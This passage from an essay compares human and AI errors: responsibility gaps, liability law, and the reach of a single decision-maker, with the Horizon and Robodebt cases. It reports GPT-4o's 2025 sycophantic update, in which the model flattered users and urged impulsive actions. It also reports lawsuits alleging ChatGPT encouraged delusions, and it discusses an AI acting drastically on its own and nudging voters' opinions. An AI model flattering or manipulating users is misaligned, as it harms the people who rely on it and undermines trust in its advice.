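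Recruiters share prejudices too, but these are stronger at some employers than at others. *Picking on the Same Person* cites research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. A Black applicant who faced prejudice at one of those firms had a better chance elsewhere. If every firm used one equally biased model, the applicant would have no fairer employer to try.

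Some human institutions also leave people no alternative. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society in which warriors have all the wealth and respect. A contest at age sixteen decides who becomes a warrior. Even if every child had equally good training, a gifted scribe who couldn't throw a javelin would have no route to a good life. Jain and colleagues judge such a bottleneck by how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls them. They want societies to offer more routes to success and more than one way to assess people.

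Their test applies to human rules as well as to algorithms. A law that bars everyone with a criminal record from a profession excludes the same people at every workplace, even if officials judge each case by hand, because they all have to follow the law. AI makes it easier for employers to end up with a common rule that nobody enacted. By May 2023, more than 60% of the 100 largest American companies were using algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They didn't necessarily all use the same model, since vendors often build a separate one for each client. But at pymetrics, 42 models each served more than one company, and an applicant rejected at one company because of such a model would have got the same score at any other company using it.

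## Who answers for the errors

If one model rejects an applicant at company after company, the applicant will want someone to answer for it. The employer can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the training data. A recruiter who made the same mistake could at least be identified and would have a manager. Critics therefore argue that human and AI errors differ in kind, even when they do equal harm, because people can be held accountable for their errors.

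Answering for an error can involve compensation, deterrence, explanation and blame. Suppose a hospital patient gets ten times the right dose of a drug and suffers kidney damage. Someone should pay for the patient's care and lost income, and the hospital needs a reason to be more careful next time. The patient should also hear what went wrong, and anyone who acted badly may deserve blame. One lawsuit can do all of this, but the four are often handled separately. For example, an insurance fund can pay victims without blaming anybody, and a crash investigation can explain an accident without compensating those who were hurt.

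In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher John Danaher (2022) reviews similar distinctions and discusses a European report on self-driving cars. The report warns that there may be nobody to explain a crash, to blame for it, to pay for it or to bear the duty of preventing the next one.

### How a machine could leave nobody responsible

Philosophers have worried most about blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its usual form, which runs roughly like this:

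1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who relies on the specification takes over responsibility. If someone burns down a house with a normal candle, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
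3. A machine that learns on the job changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Nobody then has enough control for it to be fair to hold them responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog that learns to walk more efficiently starts galloping around the flat to save battery power and injures a small child. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop. Matthias thinks society won't give up learning machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. Society therefore faces a responsibility gap, in which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for a harm, even though the harm seems to call for it.

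In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applies the idea to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The designers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and a weapon that really chooses for itself can do things they never foresaw. Blaming the designers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

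The commander who launched the aircraft is a more plausible candidate, since commanders already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more a weapon decides, the less the commander controls who dies. That leaves the machine, and Sparrow argues that we could punish it only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment.

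Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. This part of his argument is hard to extend to civilian life. Hospitals keep treating patients even though some die through nobody's fault. Matthias notes that society already handles such accidents by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance, so victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

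### Whether the gap is real, and whether it matters

Some philosophers deny that the gap exists. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to accommodate new technologies. Danaher summarizes Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine can't be responsible either, then it is a mistake to demand a responsible party, so there is still no gap.

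The second half skips a step. The parents of the injured child may accept that no person is to blame and still think the arrangement is wrong, because it allows the sale of a product that can hurt children without anyone answering for the harm.

*Find the Gap* argues more modestly, and it seems rightly, that people also act all the time with incomplete knowledge and control. If that were enough to cancel responsibility, we could hardly hold anyone responsible for anything.

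Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may exist but doubts that they do much harm. He imagines an engineer who builds and releases an autonomous vehicle without trying to find out how it might hurt people, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted that particular accident, but she was plainly negligent. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone involved took proper care and meant no harm. Careless and malicious people can still be blamed, punished and made to pay damages, so the gap doesn't excuse carelessness. Königs adds that it may be fair to hold people liable for harm they caused even if they don't deserve blame.

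This is a good answer to the worry about deterrence if outsiders can find out whether a company was careless. Outsiders would need the records of what its staff tested, what they found and how they responded, which the company holds.

Large numbers also weaken the claim that developers don't know what their machines will do. The developer of the hypothetical chatbot that does serious harm in one reply in a million can't predict which of 2.5 billion daily replies will hurt someone. But if the developer knows the rate and the errors are independent, it can predict the day's total of 2,500 to within about 100. Matthias dismisses such statistics because we can know that 97% of lifts run well without knowing who is responsible when one doesn't. He may be right about the single case, but the developer chose to release the product knowing roughly how many people would get hurt, and a doctor rarely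 knows that much about the year ahead.

Some harm remains that a careful developer couldn't reasonably have prevented. Careful doctors cause such harm too. Danaher even thinks some gaps in responsibility are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients has to fail one of them, and may carry the choice for life. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to carry it. That would benefit the doctor, but the family of the patient who died may feel they have lost the only person who could explain the decision.

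### The nearest person takes the blame

Matthias feared that nobody would answer for a machine's errors. In practice somebody often does, but it may be the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how people assigned blame after several famous accidents involving automation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the automated system and its designers.

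One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. No instrument in the control room directly showed how much was left, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

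The operators had made a serious mistake, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. The press gave much less attention to the control room's designers and to the managers. The managers had known for weeks about the clogged equipment that set off the accident, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

Elish sees the same risk in self-driving cars. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across an Arizona road at night. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, but they charged the employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. She had reportedly been watching a video, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had assigned her to watch a road for hours while a machine drove, and people are bad at that.

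Elish chose these cases because they illustrate her idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. But the pattern is a reason to be suspicious when a company promises that a human will always make the final decision. In the Kenyan clinics that tested an AI assistant, clinicians could reject any of its advice, and experts judged some of the most urgent warnings unsafe. A clinician would be the obvious person to blame for hurting a patient by following an unsafe warning, or for ignoring a good one.

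### How often people answer for their errors

Malpractice claim records suggest that people seldom answer for their own errors, although the argument that human and AI errors differ in kind assumes that they do.

In a Harvard study, Localio, Lawthers, Brennan and colleagues (1991) matched the records of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984 with malpractice claims. Reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 of the patients, eight of whom filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated that 1.53% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%.

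Most of the claims in the sample involved no negligent injury, in the reviewers' judgment. The researchers estimated that New York had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims that year. At a claim rate of 1.53%, those injuries would account for only about 416 of the claims. Many negligent doctors therefore never faced a claim, and some of the doctors who had to defend themselves had been careful.

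The estimate is based on only eight people, the records are more than forty years old, and reviewers can disagree about what counts as negligence. But *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000) repeated the analysis with almost 15,000 records from 1992 and again found a poor match between negligence and claims.

So few claims can't deter much. Suppose a negligent injury costs a patient $500,000. If 1.53% of such patients claim, and every claim succeeds in full, the hospital will pay $7,650 per injury on average. A precaution that costs $10,000 for each injury it prevents would then lose the hospital money, although it would save patients fifty times its cost. (Doctors also worry about their patients and their reputations, so money isn't the only thing that makes them careful.)

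At the same claim rate, volume makes it harder for an AI company to escape. A doctor who negligently injures five patients in a career has only a small chance of ever facing a claim from one of them:

1 − (1 − 0.0153)⁵ ≈ 7%

A company whose program negligently injured 1,000 people would expect about 15 claims, and would almost certainly face at least one. If one fault caused all the injuries, a single claim could reveal it. But the other 985 people would get no compensation unless they learned of the fault and came forward.

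Judges have even less to fear from their mistakes. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed no lawyer for the girl, who thought surgeons were removing her appendix. She learned the truth after she married and couldn't have children. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that she couldn't sue the judge. American judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. The usual defence is that a judge whom any losing party could sue would be tempted to favour whoever seemed most likely to do so.

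An appeal can correct a judge's error, but it doesn't make the judge compensate the person harmed. Any compensation for a wrongful conviction comes from the public. The federal government pays up to $50,000 for each year in prison and up to $100,000 for each year on death row, but only to people who can show they were innocent, which many innocent prisoners never manage to do.

One test for a difference in kind was to imagine 10,000 doctors whom nobody could hold accountable. Judges come fairly close to this, yet most people still want them. People accept judges' immunity because judges work in public, usually give reasons, and higher courts can overturn their decisions. By the same reasoning, a machine that nobody can punish might be tolerable if an independent reviewer, and not just a second copy of the same model, can check and reverse what it does.

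Drivers who kill someone also often escape prosecution. The Center for Investigative Reporting, an American news organisation, examined pedestrian deaths in five counties around San Francisco from 2007 to 2011. Police had found 238 drivers at fault or suspected them of a crime, and 60% of them faced no criminal charges. The figure covers one region and one kind of crash, and a moment's inattention often isn't a crime.

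Drivers do better at compensation because almost every American state requires them to carry insurance. The required coverage is often only around $25,000 per injured person, which wouldn't pay for many days in intensive care.

### What the law asks of AI companies

Lawmakers and prosecutors have started to assign these jobs for AI. By early December 2026, the main rules and cases divided them like this:

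| Rule or case | Main jobs |
|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation, with some deterrence |
| British law on self-driving cars | Compensation, explanation and blame |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI | Deterrence and blame |
| Incident reporting in California and New York | Explanation, with some deterrence |

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but the technology is too complicated for the victim to prove it.

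The directive deals with Matthias's robot dog almost directly. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale, so the manufacturer can't escape liability merely by saying that the dog taught itself to gallop. In most cases the manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so some victims of an unforeseeable fault may get no compensation.

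The directive also leaves out many harms that people fear from AI. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring model or wrongly refused benefits by a program would have to rely on another law. It is unclear how courts will treat bad advice from a chatbot, since the directive covers software but not information.

Europeans injured by faulty software in a medical device may soon have an easier case than those injured by a doctor, because in most countries a doctor's patient has to prove negligence. On paper, then, victims of AI errors have a better chance of compensation than victims of human ones. They may still not be paid, particularly now that insurers are excluding AI from many policies.

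Britain has passed laws on who answers for the errors of self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires every authorised self-driving car to have a company that answers for how it drives. Under the Act, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat for the way the car drove itself, although that person must still take over when the car issues a proper request. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

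This is a sensible answer to the problem Elish describes, because it names the company before anyone is looking for a culprit. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate accidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame. A company that hides safety information from the regulator can be guilty of a crime, and so can the managers responsible.

In the United States, much of the pressure comes from lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The states want to change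 the company's behaviour and establish that it did wrong. Compensation depends more on the private suits, which number over a dozen.

No court has settled these claims, so it is too early to say how much they will deter. They do show how volume can attract legal attention. An attorney general is unlikely to sue a single adviser who gave a few people terrible advice, but has much more reason to sue a company with more than a billion weekly users.

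The laws in California and New York focus on making developers explain what went wrong. Since January 2026, California has required the developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows only 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws are aimed mainly at disasters. California's list of reportable incidents includes the loss of control over a model, if it kills or injures someone, and harm from risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If a chatbot told one man that his heart attack was indigestion, the developer very probably wouldn't have to report it. The reports also go to officials, so his family might learn nothing from them.

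AI errors could be easier to explain than human errors if companies opened their records. An investigator can give a program the same case again, change one fact and see whether the answer changes, but can't do this with a driver who remembers only the sound of the crash. Matthias complains that a neural network is a black box whose knowledge we can discover only by testing it. He adds in a footnote that we can't look into other people's heads either, which is why we have examinations and psychological tests.

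AI does worse than humans when it comes to blame. A surgeon who has harmed a patient can feel remorse and apologise sincerely. A chatbot can produce the same words, but few patients would think they had received an apology. A company's managers can apologise, and deserve blame if they were careless, but they never met the patient and may not know that the error happened. This difference would remain even if error rates and totals were equal, so it is a difference in kind. It is less clear how much weight it deserves, since few of the people in the New York study who negligently injured patients ever faced a claim from them.

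### The Post Office and its computer

Horizon was ordinary accounting software that didn't learn, and nobody has suggested it had a will of its own. But British courts convicted hundreds of innocent people partly on evidence from it, and more than two decades later the authorities were still working out who should answer for those convictions.

Fujitsu supplied Horizon to the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, used it to record their sales and cash. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters repay the money, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of these cases, close to one a week.

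Some of the money recorded as missing had never existed. In 2015, a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen froze, she kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts showed £24,000 that she didn't have. She reported the error, and Fujitsu found that the same bug had affected other branches over several years.

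A bug of this kind harms nobody until people act on its output. In the Horizon cases, auditors took the figures as proof of a loss, and investigators took the loss as proof of dishonesty. Defence lawyers advised clients to plead guilty to false accounting to avoid a trial for theft. Judges and juries then trusted the computer. Most of these people never met, but their errors were closely correlated because they all relied on the same source. Any one of them could have stopped a case by asking for better evidence. An accurate count of the errors in Horizon would include these human errors as well as the software bug, but wouldn't treat them as 900 independent mistakes.

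Each court also considered only one branch. Helpline staff often told sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble. If a jury had known that hundreds of people with clean records had reported similar losses on the same system, theft would have seemed a much less likely explanation.

English law made the problem worse. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament then removed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more of the system's records to defend herself against a charge of stealing about £74,000. She went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Australia's Robodebt scheme later put welfare recipients in a similar position by leaving them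 to disprove debts that a computer had calculated.

In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to mention bugs he knew about when he gave expert evidence. The people already convicted didn't see that advice until 2020.

The explanation came mainly because 555 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. Most of the others stood until Parliament passed a law quashing them in May 2024, a few months after a television drama had made the case famous.

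Compensation was just as slow. The Post Office settled with the 555 claimants for £57.75 million in 2019, but legal costs left them only about £12 million, or roughly £20,000 each. Government schemes later paid much more, and the total passed £1 billion in 2025. By then many victims had died. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them. Police were still investigating at the time, and nobody had faced criminal charges over the prosecutions.

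Horizon shows that a machine doesn't need to be autonomous for nobody to answer for its errors. It was a conventional program, the kind for which Matthias thought somebody could always find the error and hold the programmer responsible. For twenty years hardly anyone did, because the organisations that could have explained the errors had strong reasons not to. But defenders of AI can't simply count Horizon as human error, since without the software the Post Office would have had no false shortfalls to prosecute.

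## When one decision-maker reaches millions of people

The Horizon bug that entered the same transfer four times could occur at any post office branch that used the software, whereas a bookkeeper who made the same mistake would have affected one branch. Critics of AI see this as a difference in kind between human and machine error.

A decision-maker's reach is the number of people whom it, or one change to it, affects. A million doctors who each see 25 patients a day handle 25 million consultations, but each doctor reaches at most a few thousand people a year. A doctor who changes her mind about antibiotics changes only her own prescriptions. If one model handled all 25 million consultations, the volume would be the same, but an update could change how it treated every patient by the next morning.

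Reach also differs from correlation. A million doctors who learned from the same bad textbook would make correlated errors, but nobody could change how they all practise in an afternoon.

### Why an answer works like a policy

A doctor usually decides what to tell the patient in the room. A chatbot gets much the same question from thousands of people and often can't tell them apart, so its way of answering applies to all of them.

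*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. It says that because so many people with different needs write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

They suggest imagining that 1,000 users send the same message, asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. A few may want to hurt someone, but most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find. The best reply to the whole group is probably to say which chemicals to keep apart and why. A request for step-by-step instructions for making the gas deserves more caution, because the wording suggests a worse purpose.

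The reasoning can be written as a formula, though the constitution doesn't use one. Let q be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, b the benefit to each of the others, and h the extra harm that each misuser could do with it. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − q) × b > q × h

If one sender in 1,000 is malicious, answering is worthwhile unless the harm from that sender is at least 999 times the benefit to each of the others. The harm is very probably smaller than that for a cleaning question, but it would be large enough for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Askell and colleagues accept that some requests call for refusal even if only one user in a million would cause harm. Other requests are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would hardly help them.

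The same message can get different replies because models generate text partly at random. A model's policy for that message may therefore be a set of odds, such as helping nine times in ten and refusing once.

Thinking this way also gives a reason for restraint. If Claude finds evidence of a massive fraud while working for a company, Askell and colleagues want it to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over acting drastically on its own. One of their reasons is that its errors can be "duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct. If 1,000 accountants each misread an innocent client's books, some would call the police, but others would ask a colleague or go back to the client. A model with a strong tendency to call the police might report nearly all 1,000 clients.

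These passages date from January 2026. Anthropic calls the constitution a living document and keeps the current version on its website, so later wording may differ.

Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgment and keeps strict rules for a few very dangerous cases. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, objects that this overlooks one of the main benefits of rules, which is that people can debate them, settle on them and then all follow them, even those who disagreed. The essay proposes that models use their moral intuitions as human judges do, to interpret rules in situations nobody foresaw.

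This objection is stronger when one decision-maker reaches millions of people. A single judge's discretion has a limited effect because other judges use theirs differently. But a model that uses its discretion the same way in millions of conversations creates something much like a rule, except that nobody has written it down or debated it. A written rule can also be wrong for millions of people at once, though.

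### An update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

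By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The cause was a set of changes that had each looked useful. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding replies that score well on several measures, and for this update it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

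OpenAI had tested the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to release the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

A small trial can easily miss a harm that matters at full scale. Suppose that a change in personality leads one user in 100,000 to do something disastrous, such as stopping an essential medicine. The chance that a trial with 10,000 users includes even one such case is

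1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

At a rate of one case per 100,000 users, the expected number of cases among 500 million users is 5,000. That rate is invented, and OpenAI's two statements give no count of people harmed. But the calculation shows why a developer can't rely on a trial in which everyone seems happy.

The friends of 500 million people may well flatter them more in total than ChatGPT did that weekend. But ChatGPT became more flattering across its users on the same Friday, and a single company could stop it on the Monday.

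### One rule for everybody's income

An automated system can reach many people without advanced AI. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used a system known as Robodebt to look for welfare recipients it had overpaid. The system took a person's earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

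Averaging works for someone with a steady wage but fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would attribute A$1,000 of unreported income to every fortnight in which she truthfully reported none. The government might then demand that she repay benefits unless she could supply better information.

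The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each on average, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but the government admitted that income averaging gave it no proper legal basis for the claims. The judge called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" and said ministers and senior officials should have known that the method was unreliable. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money that she says he didn't owe.

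One caseworker who misunderstood part-time work could have wronged a few hundred people before a colleague noticed. Robodebt applied the misunderstanding to the whole country. Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, the regulator of Australia's banks and insurers. But the government kept the scheme for almost three more years.

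The government later agreed to withdraw the debts, refund what it had collected and pay A$112 million to settle a class action. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it recovered.

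The department conceded that another set of welfare debts was also unlawful. These debts totalled A$4.31 billion and affected even more people, almost three million Australians, according to the University of Sydney (2025).

### Advice that reached parents before computers did

People had this kind of reach long before chatbots, and some did great harm with it. For much of the twentieth century, experts advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which increases the risk of sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby.

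*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) examined 83 books and pamphlets on baby care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s, nearly all recommended putting babies to sleep on their back or side, but from 1954 to 1988 a substantial share recommended the front. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front in its 1956 edition. Spock later said that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might get a flattened head. Many other writers repeated his reasons, although nobody had tested them.

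There were earlier signs of danger. In a study published in 1944, 68% of the infants who had died this way had been lying on their front, according to The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026). A short campaign against front sleeping followed. A paediatrician then covered babies' faces with blankets, found that they still got enough oxygen, and rejected the theory that the infants who died had suffocated.

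By 1970 two studies had compared babies who died with healthy ones. Gilbert and colleagues later pooled the results and found that the odds of death were about three times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 7.47, so a doctor in 1970 could reasonably have been unsure. But nobody pooled the results then, and no further study of sleeping position appeared until 1986. Britain began its national "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. Deaths fell by 50% to 70% in many countries that changed their advice.

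Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the old advice caused about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, or nearly 12 babies a week. They estimate 50,000 or more deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the figure for England and Wales crude. It assumes that, with better advice, the death rate throughout the period would have been 0.6 per 1,000 births, as it was in the year after the campaign. Other causes may account for part of the difference, but the steep fall in deaths once the advice changed is strong evidence that the old advice killed a great many babies.

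The popularity of the advice also helped hide the harm. Families whose babies were already at low risk were more likely to do what experts recommended, so babies who slept on their front often had other advantages. This made front sleeping look safer than it was. In studies done before the advice changed, the odds of death were roughly three times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back. In later studies, when careful parents had stopped putting babies to sleep on their front, the odds were about seven times as high. Advice from a popular chatbot could be hard to evaluate for the same reason, especially if mostly cautious people followed it.

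The three cases differ greatly in how long the correction took:

| Case | Warning | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | Users' reactions, April 25–27, 2025 | April 28–29, 2025 | A few days |
| Robodebt | Heavy criticism by the end of 2016 | November 2019 | Almost three years |
| Infant sleep advice in Britain | Two studies by 1970 | November 1991 | About 21 years |

OpenAI was by far the fastest to correct its error. It could watch how people reacted and replace the model for everyone, while Spock could not edit the books already on parents' shelves. The Australian government also controlled its system centrally, but it kept using it. Central control allows a quick correction only if whoever has it wants to make one, and OpenAI had a reason to because the behaviour its users complained about also embarrassed the company.

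### The comparison with high office

A regulator who approves a drug, a committee that writes a treatment guideline and a ruler who starts a war can each change millions of lives with one decision. Such reach therefore distinguishes a widely used model from an ordinary doctor or adviser, but not from humanity as a whole. The fair human baseline for a popular chatbot may be someone who holds high office.

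We already treat decision-makers who reach millions of people differently, and not because they make more mistakes. We expect a drug regulator to publish its rules, give reasons and disclose conflicts of interest, and we let courts review its decisions. A family doctor has duties too, but few of us would expect her to consult the public before changing how she treats a common illness.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended similar safeguards for automated government decisions. People affected should have a clear way to ask for a review, departments should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also suggested a body to audit such systems. All these safeguards would have been just as useful if clerks had applied the averaging rule by hand.

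Parts of Claude's constitution already read like a code of conduct for an official. Many people think it is fine to praise a gift they dislike, but Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to tell even white lies, partly because it talks to so many people that small deceptions could badly damage trust. They also want it to keep its opinions on subjects such as abortion to itself by default, as most professionals who deal with the public do. We would be uneasy if an election official argued about abortion at the polling station, even if we accept the same behavior from a guest at a dinner party.

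Publishing the constitution is another practice that suits high office. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, argues that publication lets people see what a company is trying to make its model do and which behaviour is unintended. He thinks this matters more as models take on larger roles. Publication doesn't guarantee that the model behaves as described. OpenAI's model flattered people after the April update even though the company's published guidelines already discouraged flattery.

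A chatbot is also harder for outsiders to check than a guideline. Gilbert and colleagues could take 83 texts from library shelves and see what each had told parents. A chatbot gives advice in private conversations and words it slightly differently each time. If it gave bad advice about infant sleep, each parent might see only one reply, and nobody outside the company might see the pattern. Researchers can test a model, but they would find the bad advice only if they thought to ask the right questions.

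One objection to the comparison with high office is that a chatbot gives advice that nobody has to follow. A user who dislikes the answer can ignore it, ask a friend or try another chatbot, whereas an Australian who ignored a Robodebt letter might hear from a debt collector. A chatbot therefore has less influence than its number of users suggests. Even the clinicians in Kenya, who saw urgent warnings from their AI tool, left much of its advice unused.

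The objection is right about power, but special care is still needed. Spock couldn't make parents follow his advice either, yet many babies, who had no say in the matter, died because their parents trusted experts like him.

The right comparison depends on what the system does. A chatbot that answers questions is probably best compared to someone who writes a medical guideline or a hugely popular book on childcare. We don't elect these people, but we can expect them to test their advice, look for evidence of harm and correct the advice promptly. A program that cuts off benefits or denies bail is better compared to a public authority, and the people it affects should also be able to appeal. An AI agent that acts on its own falls somewhere between the two, depending on what its user lets it do.

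### What millions of people come to believe

Advice can also change opinions. Askell and colleagues worry that Claude could have an outsized effect on society if it nudged people towards its own views, and they want to avoid "a homogenization of views".

A chatbot used by millions of voters could change the result of a referendum by persuading a small share of them. Suppose 50 million voters ask it about the referendum, and its answers lead one in 200 to switch from no to yes. That is 250,000 people, and the gap between the sides moves by 500,000 because each switch removes a no vote and adds a yes vote. These numbers are invented, but some referendums have been decided by smaller margins. No single user would notice anything odd. A columnist who persuaded the same share of 20,000 readers would change 100 votes, and another columnist would probably be persuading readers to vote the other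 way.

There is some experimental evidence that AI suggestions can make people's judgments more alike. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who saw Claude Sonnet's suggestions did worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong. But the questions were difficult and had correct answers, and the experiment measured what people decided while they could see the suggestions. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether years of using chatbots would make people's politics, moral views or writing more alike.

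Competition between companies may not add much variety. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, written by an OpenAI researcher, describes putting questions to both ChatGPT and Claude for a lecture and finding their responses more similar than different. The test was informal, but its result fits the finding that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Yet flattery could move users' views further apart, even when they all use the same system. A model that tells everyone they are right makes a vegan and a cattle farmer each more confident in what they already thought. An AI company that checked only whether its users were becoming more alike would miss this.

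Newspapers, churches and television networks have shaped the opinions of millions too. But a broadcaster usually sends the same programme to everyone, so its critics can watch it. A chatbot can give each person a different argument for the same conclusion, so outsiders might miss a slant they could easily spot in a broadcast.

### One judge for a whole country

Suppose a country replaces all its judges with one woman who works fast enough to decide every case. She makes exactly as many errors as they did, with equally serious consequences. She is human, so nobody can object that a machine is doing the job.

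Some people would be better off. Like the identical clerks, she would treat similar cases alike. If a higher authority showed her that she had misunderstood a law, she could apply it correctly in every court the next day.

But a small change of mind would now have large effects. Suppose she sentences 20,000 burglars a year and decides that each deserves one more month in prison. Each year's burglars will serve about 1,670 extra years between them. An ordinary judge who sentenced 50 burglars a year and did the same would add about four years. She may be right that the old sentences were too short, but a change this large would normally go through a legislature, with a debate and a vote.

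People would also have more reason to corrupt her than an ordinary judge, because anyone with a hold over her could control the outcome of every lawsuit in the country, rather than the one verdict a bribe might usually buy. Lawyers would study her moods and favourite arguments as closely as some traders study a central banker's speeches.

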